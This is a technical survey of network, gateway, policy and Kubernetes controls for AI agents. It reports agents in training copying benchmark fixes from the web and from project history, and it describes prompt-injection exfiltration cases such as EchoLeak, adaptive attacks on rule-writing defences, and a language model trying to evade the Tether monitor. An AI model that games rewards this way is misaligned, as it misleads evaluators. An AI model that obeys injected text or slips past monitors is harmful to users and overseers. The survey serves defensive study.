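Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, describe how they contained coding agents during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Each attempt ran in its own container. They used proxy variables to give the agent a connection and relied on the cluster's network layer to contain it. The network layer refused all direct outbound traffic and left two routes open, a tunnel back to the training system and a package proxy that required authentication. An agent that cleared the variables would therefore lose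 its connection instead of bypassing the controls.

They also check that the block is in force. Each time a container starts, a probe tries to connect to three cloud metadata addresses, from which a cloud machine can fetch information about itself, often including credentials. If any of them responds, the attempt fails immediately. This is a negative test of the kind recommended for the refund limit. It would catch a cluster with no policy installed but miss a policy that blocked only those three addresses, so an operator copying the idea should also probe an ordinary outside site.

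The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a weaker block, which stops containers from reaching five GitHub hostnames by editing the hosts file, a list inside the container that programs check before asking DNS. The edit doesn't cover copies of the code on other sites, and a program that already has an IP address never checks the file. An agent with administrator rights could also undo the edit. The Center warns that its fixes may not be complete.

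Agents in such sandboxes often have administrator rights. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training teams of cooperating agents at the company General Reasoning. These agents have a root shell and can rewrite almost any file in the sandbox, including the system's own tools. The researchers therefore trust nothing inside the sandbox and keep the network rules in an outside proxy and a Kubernetes network policy.

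### What agents do with an open connection

Coding benchmarks provide some of the best measurements of how agents use unrestricted network access. In these tests, agents fetch answers, and no attacker directs them to steal data. The results are still relevant to data theft because a connection that can request a web page can also send data out in the request.

SWE-bench Pro asks an agent to fix bugs in public software projects. The projects' developers have already fixed them, so the answer is usually on the web and sometimes in the project history that comes with the container. Naman Jain works at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, and had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its "max" setting. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that the agent found the finished fix on the web in 57% of the attempts and copied it almost word for word.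 In 9% it took the fix from the project history. (Liu and colleagues cite these figures as shares of the cheating, but Jain gives them as shares of all attempts.)

Jain then removed the history and blocked network access by default, except through a proxy to an allowlist of package registries, the public services where programmers download code libraries.

| Model | Score with both open | Score with both sealed | Drop in points |
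|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |

The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. On a second benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 Max lost 9.1 points and Composer 2.5 lost 7.5. OpenAI's models generally lost less there. For example, GPT-5.5 lost 3.4 points at a high effort setting.

Jain sealed the history and the network together, so these figures don't show how much the network block achieved by itself. The audit suggests the network block mattered more for Opus 4.8, since web lookups were about six times as common as history searches. Some of the drop may also come from agents losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and that telling a model to keep working without stopping increased its attempts to find the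 answer.

In a smaller test of their own, Liu and colleagues found the opposite: the agent used the project history more often than the network. They left both routes open to a model with 27 billion parameters for 60 attempts, and its pass rate rose from 50% to 65%. Of its 39 successes, 19 used an existing fix. The agent got the fix from the project history in 17 of those and fetched code over the network in 7, so some did both. Egress controls could not have stopped the history searches, because the answer was already in the container.

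When Zarov and colleagues removed later changes from the project history in their training tasks, the agents used the network instead. In one audit of a set of coding tasks, agents downloaded the project or the proposed fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions earned an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. Training makes this worse because a model that earns a reward through an open route learns to use it more often. An operator who blocks one route should therefore expect a capable agent to try others, even with no attacker involved.

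### Checking paths and methods

Zarov and colleagues could not disconnect their sandboxes from the network, because many tasks have to install packages or download models. Instead, they built a proxy that decrypts and checks each request. Such a proxy presents its own certificate for the destination site, which the sandbox accepts because the operator has added the proxy's certificate authority to the sandbox's list of trusted issuers. If the proxy's rules allow the request, the proxy sends it to the real site over a second encrypted connection.

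Each sandbox has its own ordered list of rules on host, path and method. The specific rules come first, followed by ready-made permissions for common package registries, and then a default rule that denies everything else. When the proxy refuses a request, it returns an error with the reason, so the agent's tools fail immediately instead of hanging until they time out.

The order of the rules matters because an agent can also find the answer through a package registry. The public Go registry supplies later versions of the project the agent is supposed to repair, and these contain the fix. So do copies of the project under other owners' names. The team therefore puts the rules that block the project and its copies before the rule that allows the registry.

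A sandbox may also need more access during setup than while the agent is working. The environment software switches to stricter rules before the agent's first command, and the switch finishes only when the proxy has closed every connection opened under the old rules. Otherwise, a download started during setup could keep a connection open through which data could leave.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, which the company used to train Beam. A component attached to each sandbox receives all of its network packets and recreates only the connections that the policy allows, so the sandbox never connects directly to an outside machine. The component checks the destination, the protocol, the preceding DNS lookup and, where necessary, the name in the TLS session. Allowed connections then go to a shared egress service, which logs each request and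 the sandbox that made it. The policy can also redirect package requests to an internal copy of a registry or to a snapshot of it. A snapshot taken before the bug was fixed would solve the problem with the Go service without a list of forbidden projects.

Decrypting traffic for inspection has drawbacks. Programs that keep their own list of trusted issuers need extra setup, and some accept only one certificate, a practice called pinning. Reflection AI found that strict pinning can't work with interception, so the operator has to block such a program or let its traffic through unread. The proxy also handles every password and customer record in readable form, which makes it an attractive target for attackers.

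Rules that restrict HTTP methods help, but they don't stop all data from leaving. Allowing only GET requests to a package registry prevents an agent from uploading a file there, but the agent can still write data into the address it requests. That data might end up only in the registry's own logs, where it is of little use to an attacker. But an attacker who can read a site's logs can steal a record through GET requests alone.

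Both designs exist mainly to keep agents from cheating in training, and neither report includes a test against an attacker trying to get data out.

### Allowed destinations that accept data

An allowlist stops data from going to unlisted destinations, but not to a listed one where an attacker can collect it. Code hosts, shared document services and cloud storage all let anyone open an account, and an agent may have good reasons to use any of them.

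EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security made public in June 2025, could let an outsider extract a company's confidential data by sending an email. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email and documents. The outsider could email an employee instructions hidden in ordinary-looking text. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot might retrieve the email together with confidential material and follow the instructions. Its answer would then include an image whose address contained some of that material, and the employee's browser would automatically request the image, sending the material out with the request.

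Microsoft already restricted which sites could supply images, but one of the approved Microsoft services would fetch outside addresses on request, so data could reach the attacker through it. The request came from the employee's browser, so an egress rule on the servers running Copilot would not have applied to it. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. To prevent this kind of theft, an operator has to control the links and images in the agent's answers and check the allowlist for services that pass requests on to other sites.

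### The model endpoint

The shop's contract can set what its model provider does with the records in the shop's prompts, but an attacker may be a customer of the same provider. The Amazon host name in the Cilium rule serves many customers in that region. If hostile text gets the agent to run code that calls this host with the attacker's credential, the shop's records arrive in the attacker's account. The lookup, address and certificate would match those of a normal prompt, so the Cilium rule would let the request through.

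A proxy that decrypts the traffic can stop this by replacing the agent's credential with the shop's own, as a credential proxy does. It can also limit the agent to the path that accepts prompts and refuse paths that store files. Podala Narasimha's gateway can sit in front of the model too, and the pod then wouldn't need its direct connection to Amazon.

Some model hosts also run tools for the model, such as web search. Those searches start from the host's network, where the company's egress rules don't apply. A company that blocks web access from its pods but turns on the host's search tool gives its agent another route to the web.

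### Messages sent through permitted tools

Pirch and colleagues tested two routes by which data could leave four open-source agents. They tried to make each agent fetch an arbitrary web address and message a person it had no reason to contact. Only NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container with a network filter, blocked the web fetch. All four sent the message.

The tests used recommended default settings and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. The results therefore don't show how often each attack would work, or how the agents would perform under stricter settings. Still, the difference for NemoClaw is what one would expect from a filter on destinations. A messaging service is a single destination whether the message goes to a customer or a thief, and an agent that talks to its users through that service needs access to it.

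The shop's email agent has the same weakness. In the Kubernetes design, it would ask the gateway for the email tool, and the tool would send the message from another pod. The agent's egress rule would record only a normal connection to the gateway. A limit on recipients, such as allowing only the customer in the current conversation, has to go in the gateway or the tool, where the recipient's address is available as a separate value.

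IronClaw, another of the four, already had an allowlist of web addresses for some of its tools, but the arbitrary fetch still succeeded. Pirch and colleagues recommend applying the same limits to browsing, messaging, email, shell commands and add-on programs, because an attacker blocked from one of these will use another.

### Is agent security a networking problem?

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network is the natural place to control agents. Many current defences depend on the agent's own model to notice an attack, so the model has to enforce the rules meant to restrain it. Network engineers have long secured communication between untrusted machines by checking traffic at the boundaries. Ethane, a 2007 design for company networks, put all the rules in a central controller and had simple switches enforce them. Its designers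 stressed that this works only if all traffic passes through an enforcement point. Other projects of that period blocked all communication until the receiver or a policy permitted it.

Tran and colleagues argue that an agent can't be relied on to block its own leaks if an attacker can manipulate it. This seems right for the choice of destinations, and the experience with proxy variables supports it. It also fits their reading of the end-to-end argument (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984), which is often taken to mean that networks should stay simple and leave complex functions to the machines at either end. They read it more narrowly, as saying that a function belongs at the ends only if the machines there can carry it out completely.

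Tran and colleagues accept that fixed rules can keep an agent away from an unapproved service but can't stop it from sharing too much with an approved one. Their example is medical details, which are appropriate in a health app but violate privacy when they reach a restaurant-booking service. An agent that books restaurants must be able to reach that service, so a rule about destinations allows it to send the medical details along with the reservation.

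To deal with this, they propose a checkpoint, or sidecar, next to each agent. It would allow, redact or refuse each request, or refer it to a person. A central system that the agents can't reach would supply the rules. The sidecar would base each decision on the sender, the recipient, the task and labels describing the data. These categories come from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits the setting it came from.

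The sidecar in this proposal also intercepts file access, memory operations and tool calls, so it is closer to an agent gateway than to an ordinary firewall. It also needs correct labels and an accurate account of the task. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may get a forbidden transfer approved by manipulating the context that the agent supplies. For example, a hijacked support agent could describe the theft of an address as a delivery enquiry. Ordinary code could reliably label records as they leave the customer database, but once the model has rewritten them in a summary, someone or something has to judge what the summary reveals. The paper includes no experiments, so it doesn't measure how often that judgment would be wrong.

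The sidecar also cannot control what happens to data after an approved transfer. If the shop sends delivery addresses to its courier, the courier's own systems and its contract with the shop determine who else gets them.

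## How is a tool call authorised at the moment it runs?

An agent gateway can limit who the shop's agent emails because it checks each tool call, including the arguments, before the tool runs.

### One call through the gateway

Podala Narasimha describes a gateway for an operations agent that looks after the programs on a company's Kubernetes cluster. In the paper's example, an alert reports errors in the checkout service, which runs in the prod-payments namespace. The agent reads the logs and decides to restart the service.

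1. The agent sends the gateway a call to the restart tool. The gateway authenticates the agent by its workload identity and, if a person set the task, authenticates that person by their token.
2. The gateway turns the call into a structured request that lists the agent, the user, the tool, its arguments (here the service and its namespace) and facts about the session. It sends the request to a policy engine.
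3. The engine applies the company's rules and answers allow, deny, or allow once a person approves.
4. Restarts in production need approval, so the gateway holds the call until an on-call engineer agrees to it.
5. The gateway forwards the call with a token that names both the user and the agent. The tool server restarts the service, and the Kubernetes API server applies its own rules to the change.

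In NIST's terms, the engine is the policy decision point and the gateway is the enforcement point. Podala Narasimha suggests two engines, Open Policy Agent (OPA) and Cedar. OPA is general-purpose and has its own rule language, Rego. Cedar is a language built for access decisions and describes each request as a principal, an action, a resource and a context. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) uses that format in a proposed layer that would govern all of a company's agents.

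The gateway also protects against changes to a tool's description after the company has accepted the tool. It stores a hash of each description, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. If a supplier later rewrites the description to plant instructions, the hash no longer matches, and the gateway blocks the tool until someone reviews it.

### Why the argument matters more than the tool

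Podala Narasimha's sample Rego policy starts from default deny. It sorts the tools into four that only read, three that disrupt running services, and one that proposes a code change for a person to review. It also contains two outright bans, on running zero copies of a service and on touching a namespace that isn't on the agent's list. For an agent assigned to prod-payments and dev-payments, it gives these results:

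| Call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read checkout's logs in prod-payments | Allow | Read-only, in the agent's own namespace |
| Read logs in another team's namespace | Deny | Namespace not on the agent's list |
| Propose a change to an approved code repository | Allow | A person reviews it before it takes effect |
| Restart checkout in prod-payments | Hold for approval | Disruptive, in production |
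| Run five copies of checkout in prod-payments | Hold for approval | Disruptive, in production |
| Run zero copies of checkout in prod-payments | Deny | Outright ban |
| Restart checkout in dev-payments | Deny | No rule allows it |

Running five copies of the service and running none are calls to the same tool with different numbers. A list of permitted tools would have to allow both or block both, although the first adds capacity and the second shuts down the company's checkout. The ban doesn't cover cutting the service from forty copies to one, which could be nearly as harmful. The policy leaves that decision to the approver.

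The refusal to restart checkout in dev-payments looks like a mistake. Podala Narasimha's table of autonomy levels lets agents make such changes in development without asking, but the policy permits disruptive tools only in namespaces whose names begin with "prod-". Saltzer and Schroeder expected default deny to produce errors like this, which are at least visible. A more dangerous error is possible with held calls, for which the policy sets both "allow" and "approval" to true in separate fields. A gateway that read only "allow" would restart the production service without waiting for approval, so a negative test should cover that case.

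Checking a tool call's arguments can also help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More*, published in July 2026, tested this on a simulated airline's customer service desk, where the tools carried out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's written policy forbade. In 78% of its failures, an agent built on the small model GPT-4o mini left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error. With four small checks that examined each proposed change against the database before it took effect, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with different random seeds gave almost the same gain.

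Nearly all of the gain came from one check, which blocked cancellations that the fare rules didn't allow. It blocked 161 cancellations, all of them correctly. The check on baggage allowances blocked 42 changes, only two of them correctly. In a second test, on a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden requests, the added checks brought no improvement. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, still attempted forbidden changes at the airline, and the checks raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6% in a single run. The checks were written from the airline's policy and tested on the same set of tasks, so the gain on unfamiliar tasks could be smaller.

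### Holding a call for a person

When the gateway holds a call for approval, Podala Narasimha's design shows the approver the requester's identity, the agent's reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the change. As with the complaints report, the approval expires and applies only to a call with the same hash.

A call whose hash matches the approved one can still have an outcome the approver didn't intend. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent approved to mark an invoice as paid. If the company blocklists the supplier an hour later, the call is still identical, but the reason for approving it no longer holds. Changing the invoice may also trigger a database rule that sends a notification nobody approved.

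The EffectMatch system ties each approval to the current state of the records, and each approval can be used only once. It makes the change inside a database transaction that it can still undo, compares everything that changed with what the application approved, and cancels the transaction if the two differ. In tests on 206 public business tasks, it let every correct change through and stopped every incorrect one. It needs to observe or block every route by which a change could persist, and it refuses to start if it can't. It can't undo a payment that has already gone to an outside bank, so it can only stop the agent from retrying or continuing.

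Better software can reduce approval fatigue but not eliminate it. A person who receives dozens of requests a day may begin to approve them without reading, and an attacker can word a request so that it looks routine. Podala Narasimha tries to limit the number of requests by offering an alternative to each direct change. The agent can open a proposal to change the configuration, which engineers review as they would a colleague's work.

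There is little evidence about how well approvers judge these requests. AgentDojo, the benchmark behind most of the results below, gives each agent one user message and then leaves it to work alone, so the user has no chance to approve anything. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) found no approvals in 6,899 recorded AgentDojo runs for this reason.

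### Rules for a single task

The Rego policy applies the same rules to every task, which is either too loose or too strict for many agents. Sending email is right when the user asked for an email but suspicious when the user asked for a summary. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a system that writes a new set of rules for each task. Its example starts with a user who asks an agent to do the jobs listed in an email from Alice.

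1. A language model reads the user's request, before any outside content arrives, and writes the first rules. They allow a search for Alice's email and nothing else.
2. The agent finds the email, which asks for a summary of recent messages on the user's Slack account. The rule-writing model proposes to allow reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack.
3. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions mechanically, compares the old rules with the new ones. The new rules permit calls that the old ones refused, so they need approval.
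4. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", and the model proposes to allow posts only to that name. This only removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
5. One of the recent messages contains hostile text that tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the rule-writing model falls for it and proposes to allow outgoing email, the solver detects the expansion, and the approver can refuse it. The agent's attempt to send the email then matches no rule and fails.

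If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that rules *P* allow, new rules *P*′ take effect without approval only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

This resembles Khan and Syed's requirement that a delegated agent's permissions can shrink but never grow. To be useful, *P* must include rules about arguments as well as tool names. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defence that only removes the tools a task doesn't need. That simpler defence let more attacks through, and fewer tasks were completed under it.

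On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, Shi and colleagues had the system accept every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore did not affect these figures, which mainly measure how well a language model (GPT-4o) writes rules. Rules based only on the user's request, with no later updates, cut the rate to 2.5%.

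When a person reviewed Progent's initial rules and every expansion of them, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so there was little to review, but a reviewer in a security experiment is probably more careful than an employee with customers waiting. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's output could loosen Progent's rules. The solver prevents this only if whoever handles the expansions rejects the bad ones.

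In other systems, people write the rules. *AgentSpec* (2025) describes a language in which each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent starts a payment and the amount exceeds a limit, the system asks the user to confirm. AgentSpec can also make the agent re-examine its own plan, but this is much weaker than asking a person, because a hijacked agent may well approve its own payment.

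### Keeping hostile text away from the plan

With Progent, the model that chooses the agent's actions still reads the hostile email, and the rules limit what it can do afterwards. Two other designs keep that text away from the choice of actions. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced the first, CaMeL, in 2025, and *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, explains CaMeL's parts. As an example, a clerk at the shop asks the agent to find the new address in a customer's last email and send it to the courier.

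1. A privileged model reads only the clerk's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts the address and sends it to the courier.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls itself.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
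4. The interpreter attaches a "capability" to the value, which records where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before the email to the courier goes out, a policy function receives the tool, its arguments and their capabilities, and allows or denies the call.

Hostile text in the customer's email can make the quarantined model return a false address. It can't add a step to the program or replace the courier with another recipient, because the program's steps and the recipient come from the clerk's request. If the clerk had asked the agent to reply to whatever address the email gave, the recipient would carry the email's tag, and a policy could block sending other customers' details there.

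In the comparison by Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes this as a much better balance of safety and usefulness than prompt-based defences achieve. However, CaMeL is hard to add to an existing agent because the developer has to rebuild the agent around the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also recommends replacing Python with a small purpose-built language. In Python, a variable can change its type while a program runs, and an error can redirect the program, which makes it difficult to prove in advance where information will go.

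Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft design called FIDES that stays closer to an ordinary agent. It gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label says whether the data is trusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted too. The confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data *x* and *y*, the result is open only to people who may read both:

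readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

FIDES then allows a tool call with serious consequences only if the decision to make it was based solely on trusted data, and allows data to be sent out only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

The second rule would stop the theft of the shop's customer records that began with a stranger's email. Each record's label would list the shop and the customer it belongs to, which is information the identity checks lacked. The agent could answer a customer about their own order, but an email containing someone else's record would fail the check because the recipient isn't on that record's label.

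The first rule is harder to work with because, in a simple agent, reading one untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted and blocks every important action afterwards. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can ask a tool to forward the contents without reading them. If it needs to know whether the email asks for a meeting, a quarantined model reads the email and answers only yes or no. Hostile text in the email can make that answer wrong, but it can't use a yes or no to pass an instruction to the planning model.

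In Costa and colleagues' test, 152 attacks succeeded without defences. With the rules on, none did, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged. The rules also cut the share of tasks that an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o completed from 84% to 42%, averaged equally over AgentDojo's four areas. FIDES completed 50% under the same rules. The paper's headline figure, that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, is the difference between these two results under the rules, 42% and 50%. A stronger reasoning model reduced the loss, raising FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Many of the remaining failures occurred because the rules worked as intended, for example on banking tasks that tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

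### Rules that remember earlier calls

FIDES can track data that passes through its planner and tools. But if an agent with a command line runs a script that copies a file, the planner may receive only a message that the script has finished. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind project, tracks labels beneath the command line.

In one example, a company lets its agent read a confidential inventory and upload status reports to GitHub, but doesn't want the inventory to leak. The system allows the agent to upload a harmless report. It also allows the agent to copy the inventory over the report, because the file stays on the machine, but the report now inherits the inventory's "sensitive" label. When the agent repeats the upload with the same command, the system refuses. Passing the inventory through several temporary files doesn't help, because the label follows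 each copy.

Tether first runs each command on a disposable layer over the machine's files. It records the command's system calls (requests to the operating system) and holds any outgoing network traffic at a proxy. From those records, it works out which files the command read, where data went and what the new labels should be. If the policy allows all of it, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise, it discards both.

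Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs of coding agents, some of which had a secret harmful task alongside their ordinary work.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 4.7% |
| Claude Code's auto mode, a language model as judge | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy in its instructions | 89.2% | 3.5% |

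The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action, which excludes those with database queries or programs left running in the background. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy on traces from the same benchmarks, so it had a better chance there than it would against unfamiliar attacks. In a separate red-team exercise, a language model tried to get past the monitor, which helped to expose tracing errors. The model succeeded 40% of the time against an early version and never against the third.

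Labels cause false alarms because they can't distinguish opening a secret file from showing the agent its contents. For example, a command that searches every file on the machine for a word also opens the secret ones. Tether then treats the agent as if it had read them all, even if the output contained nothing secret.

Kekatos and colleagues state rules about history in temporal logic, a formal notation for the order of events. Their rule against payments to strangers is

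□ ∀*p* (transfer(*p*) → ◆ known(*p*)),

which means that at every step (□), for every payee *p*, a transfer to *p* requires that *p* was already a known payee at some earlier point (◆). They didn't run an agent, but replayed recorded AgentDojo runs through a monitor to find out when the rules would have triggered. Five generic rules, such as one requiring prior approval for any payment, caught 70.1% of successful attacks but also triggered on 29.3% of harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules effectively flagged every payment.

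The rule about known payees did better. For banking tasks, it reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 (44% to 24% of harmless runs), though there were only 25 harmless runs. Detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%.

If a rule depends on history, an attacker can try to tamper with that history. When Kekatos and colleagues added one line of text, formatted like an account entry, that named the attacker as a payee, the monitor stopped flagging 94% of the banking transfers it had previously caught. They repaired the rule by counting a payee as known only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made. The planted line then never worked, and detection didn't change. An attacker who controls the bank's lookup tool could still get past the repaired rule.

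### An attacker who adapts to the rules

Most of these figures come from fixed sets of attacks. Twelve defences had looked strong in the same kind of test before Nasr and colleagues broke them. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on the language model that writes Progent's rules. The planted text described the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already authorised, in the hope that the model would permit it.

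They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the rules, and ran each condition three times. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| AgentDojo area | No defence | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack on Progent did worse than the standard one, which suggests a weak attack as much as a good defence. Narisetty and colleagues think the polite wording meant to fool the rule-writer also made the instruction less persuasive to the agent. They also used only one template and didn't improve it by trial and error, whereas the search that broke the earlier defences did refine its attacks that way.

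The choice of model also limits the result. On the office tasks, the small model didn't follow the planted instructions even without a defence, so a third of the average doesn't measure Progent's effect. A stronger model could carry out more complicated instructions, and might also write better rules. The researchers didn't test an attack that used only calls the task already allowed, and so needed no change to the rules. The result is consistent with fixed rules being harder to beat than filters, but can't establish it.

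The drawbacks were also greater in this test than Shi and colleagues had found. The agent completed 27.1% of tasks while under attack, down from 45.2%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to the model. A larger model would probably reduce this drop in completed tasks, because it would write fewer rules that block legitimate work.

### What the rules miss

Writing the rules is slow. Sistla and colleagues needed 24 rules for coding agents, along with lists of permitted hosts and files, and used a language model to refine them. They note that practical policies for SELinux, a system that restricts programs on Linux, took about five years to develop. To catch mistakes, they proved that their rules prevent seven kinds of bad outcome, such as secret data reaching an outside host, in runs of any length. The proof assumes that the labels are correct and that the tracing misses nothing.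 Progent avoids much of the manual work by generating its rules, but an ambiguous user request can still produce rules that are too broad.

CaMeL and FIDES treat what the user types as trusted, so a hostile document that the user pastes in is mislabelled from the start, as Narisetty and colleagues note. They also note that in FIDES's deployed form, data without a label counts as trusted. Costa and colleagues' test of FIDES couldn't reveal this weakness because, to get a clear baseline, they marked as untrusted every data field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used. That guaranteed correct labels, but a company labelling its own data wouldn't know which fields attackers will choose.

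Tool-call checks protect secrets less well than they block unwanted actions. Progent checks tool names and arguments but doesn't track where the data in an argument came from, so it can restrict who receives an email more easily than what the email reveals. FIDES does track the data, but only when it moves directly. If the shop's agent contacts a specialist courier only for orders that contain medicine, anyone who can observe those contacts learns something about the customers, even if the messages are blank. Costa and colleagues judge that preventing such indirect leaks would mean forbidding nearly all outside communication once an agent has read anything private. The CaMeL paper demonstrates similar leaks in CaMeL itself, including one in which an attacker triggers an error in the program.

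Finally, an action can be harmful and still comply with every rule. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the task's permissions, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product. Sistla and colleagues exclude malicious edits to a file the agent is supposed to edit, and report that 28.2% of the runs on one of their benchmarks and 22.1% on the other can't be judged without reading the content. Similarly, a hostile message could make the shop's agent reply to a customer at the correct address and say that the deadline for a refund has passed when it hasn't.

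## How does Kubernetes enforce these rules on a running agent?

A gateway can check only the calls that reach it, and its rules can be wrong. Beneath it, Kubernetes also checks the agent's pod and the changes its tools make. Podala Narasimha's October 2026 reference design for an operations agent combines these checks. The paper includes configuration files for most of the design but reports no measurements of attack success rates, delays or costs, so comparing the files is the best way to judge whether the layers support one another.

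### The checks an agent passes

An agent enters a cluster when someone sends the API server a description of the pod to run. The API server checks who sent the request and whether they are allowed to make it. It then passes the request to admission control, which accepts or rejects changes before they take effect. If the pod is accepted, Kubernetes picks a node, and software on the node starts the container. When one of the agent's tools later tries to restart a service, its request goes through the same checks at the API server.

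| Stage | Check | What it stops | What it trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone submits a pod | Image signatures, Pod Security Standards | Unapproved software, pods with access to the node itself | The signing keys and whoever configures the namespace |
| A node starts the pod | Isolation by gVisor or Kata | A kernel flaw that would give the program control of the node | gVisor, or the virtual machine software |
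| A tool requests a change | Role-based access control | Actions that the account's role doesn't include | Whoever writes the roles |
| The API server examines the change | Admission policy | Permitted actions with forbidden contents | The policy's list of accounts to check |
| A program runs | eBPF rules in the kernel | Forbidden operations, such as opening a particular file | The node's kernel, and its view of the program |

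Role-based access control (RBAC) determines which actions an account may take, on which kinds of object and in which namespace. An account without a role can do almost nothing. Podala Narasimha gives each agent a role that is limited to particular namespaces and read-only by default. The role excludes some permissions that would let the agent gain others. For example, an agent that could read stored secrets might find another account's token, and one that could run commands in other pods could use whatever those pods can access.

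RBAC can't examine the contents of a change. It can allow or forbid an account to change the number of copies of a program, but allowing five copies while forbidding zero requires an admission policy.

The Pod Security Standards are ready-made admission rules. Podala Narasimha applies the strictest set, "restricted", to the namespaces that hold agents, tools and sandboxes. This set rejects pods that request full privileges on the node, share the node's network or process list, or mount the node's folders. Each of these would make it easier for a hijacked agent to get from its pod to the node.

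### The admission policy, line by line

The design's policy for agents uses ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, a Kubernetes feature. The API server itself evaluates a few true-or-false expressions for each change, so there is no outside policy service that could go down. The policy covers Deployments and StatefulSets, the objects that specify which program Kubernetes runs and how many copies it keeps running.

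| Part of the policy | Effect |
|---|---|
| `failurePolicy: Fail` | Rejects the change if the API server can't evaluate the policy |
| `resources`, `operations` | Select requests to create, update or delete a Deployment or StatefulSet, including requests that only alter the number of copies |
| `matchConditions` | Skips the request unless the account's name begins with `system:serviceaccount:agents:`, the prefix for service accounts in the "agents" namespace |
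| Namespace rule | Rejects changes in "agents" and in any namespace whose name starts with `kube-`, where Kubernetes keeps its own components |
| Deletion rule | Rejects every deletion and tells the agent to propose the change for review instead |
| Copies rule | Rejects a change that sets the number of copies to zero |
| `validationActions` | Blocks the change and records the attempt in the audit log |

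These expressions are simple enough for a person to check in a few minutes, as Anderson wanted for a reference monitor, but they leave gaps. The namespace rule doesn't protect the namespace that contains the gateway, so an agent whose account has too broad a role could shut the gateway down. The copies rule accepts a request that omits the number of copies. This is harmless when someone submits a whole Deployment, because Kubernetes fills in a default of one. But in a request that only changes the number of copies, Kubernetes treats a missing number as zero, so an operator should test that case before relying on the rule.

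The policy also doesn't cover other ways to stop a service, such as deleting its whole namespace, which would take down every program in it. The role has to withhold permission to delete namespaces. Like Google's sample gateway, these rules list what is forbidden, and such lists have a poor record. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that programmers had published for their coding agents. Depending on the type, bypasses worked against between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists.

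### Isolating the code an agent runs

Ordinary containers on a node share its kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel or in the software that starts containers can let a program escape its container. Rashidi gives the example of Leaky Vessels, a 2024 flaw in runc, the usual software for starting containers. It left a reference to the node's files open inside the container, which a malicious container could use to escape. The developers have since fixed it.

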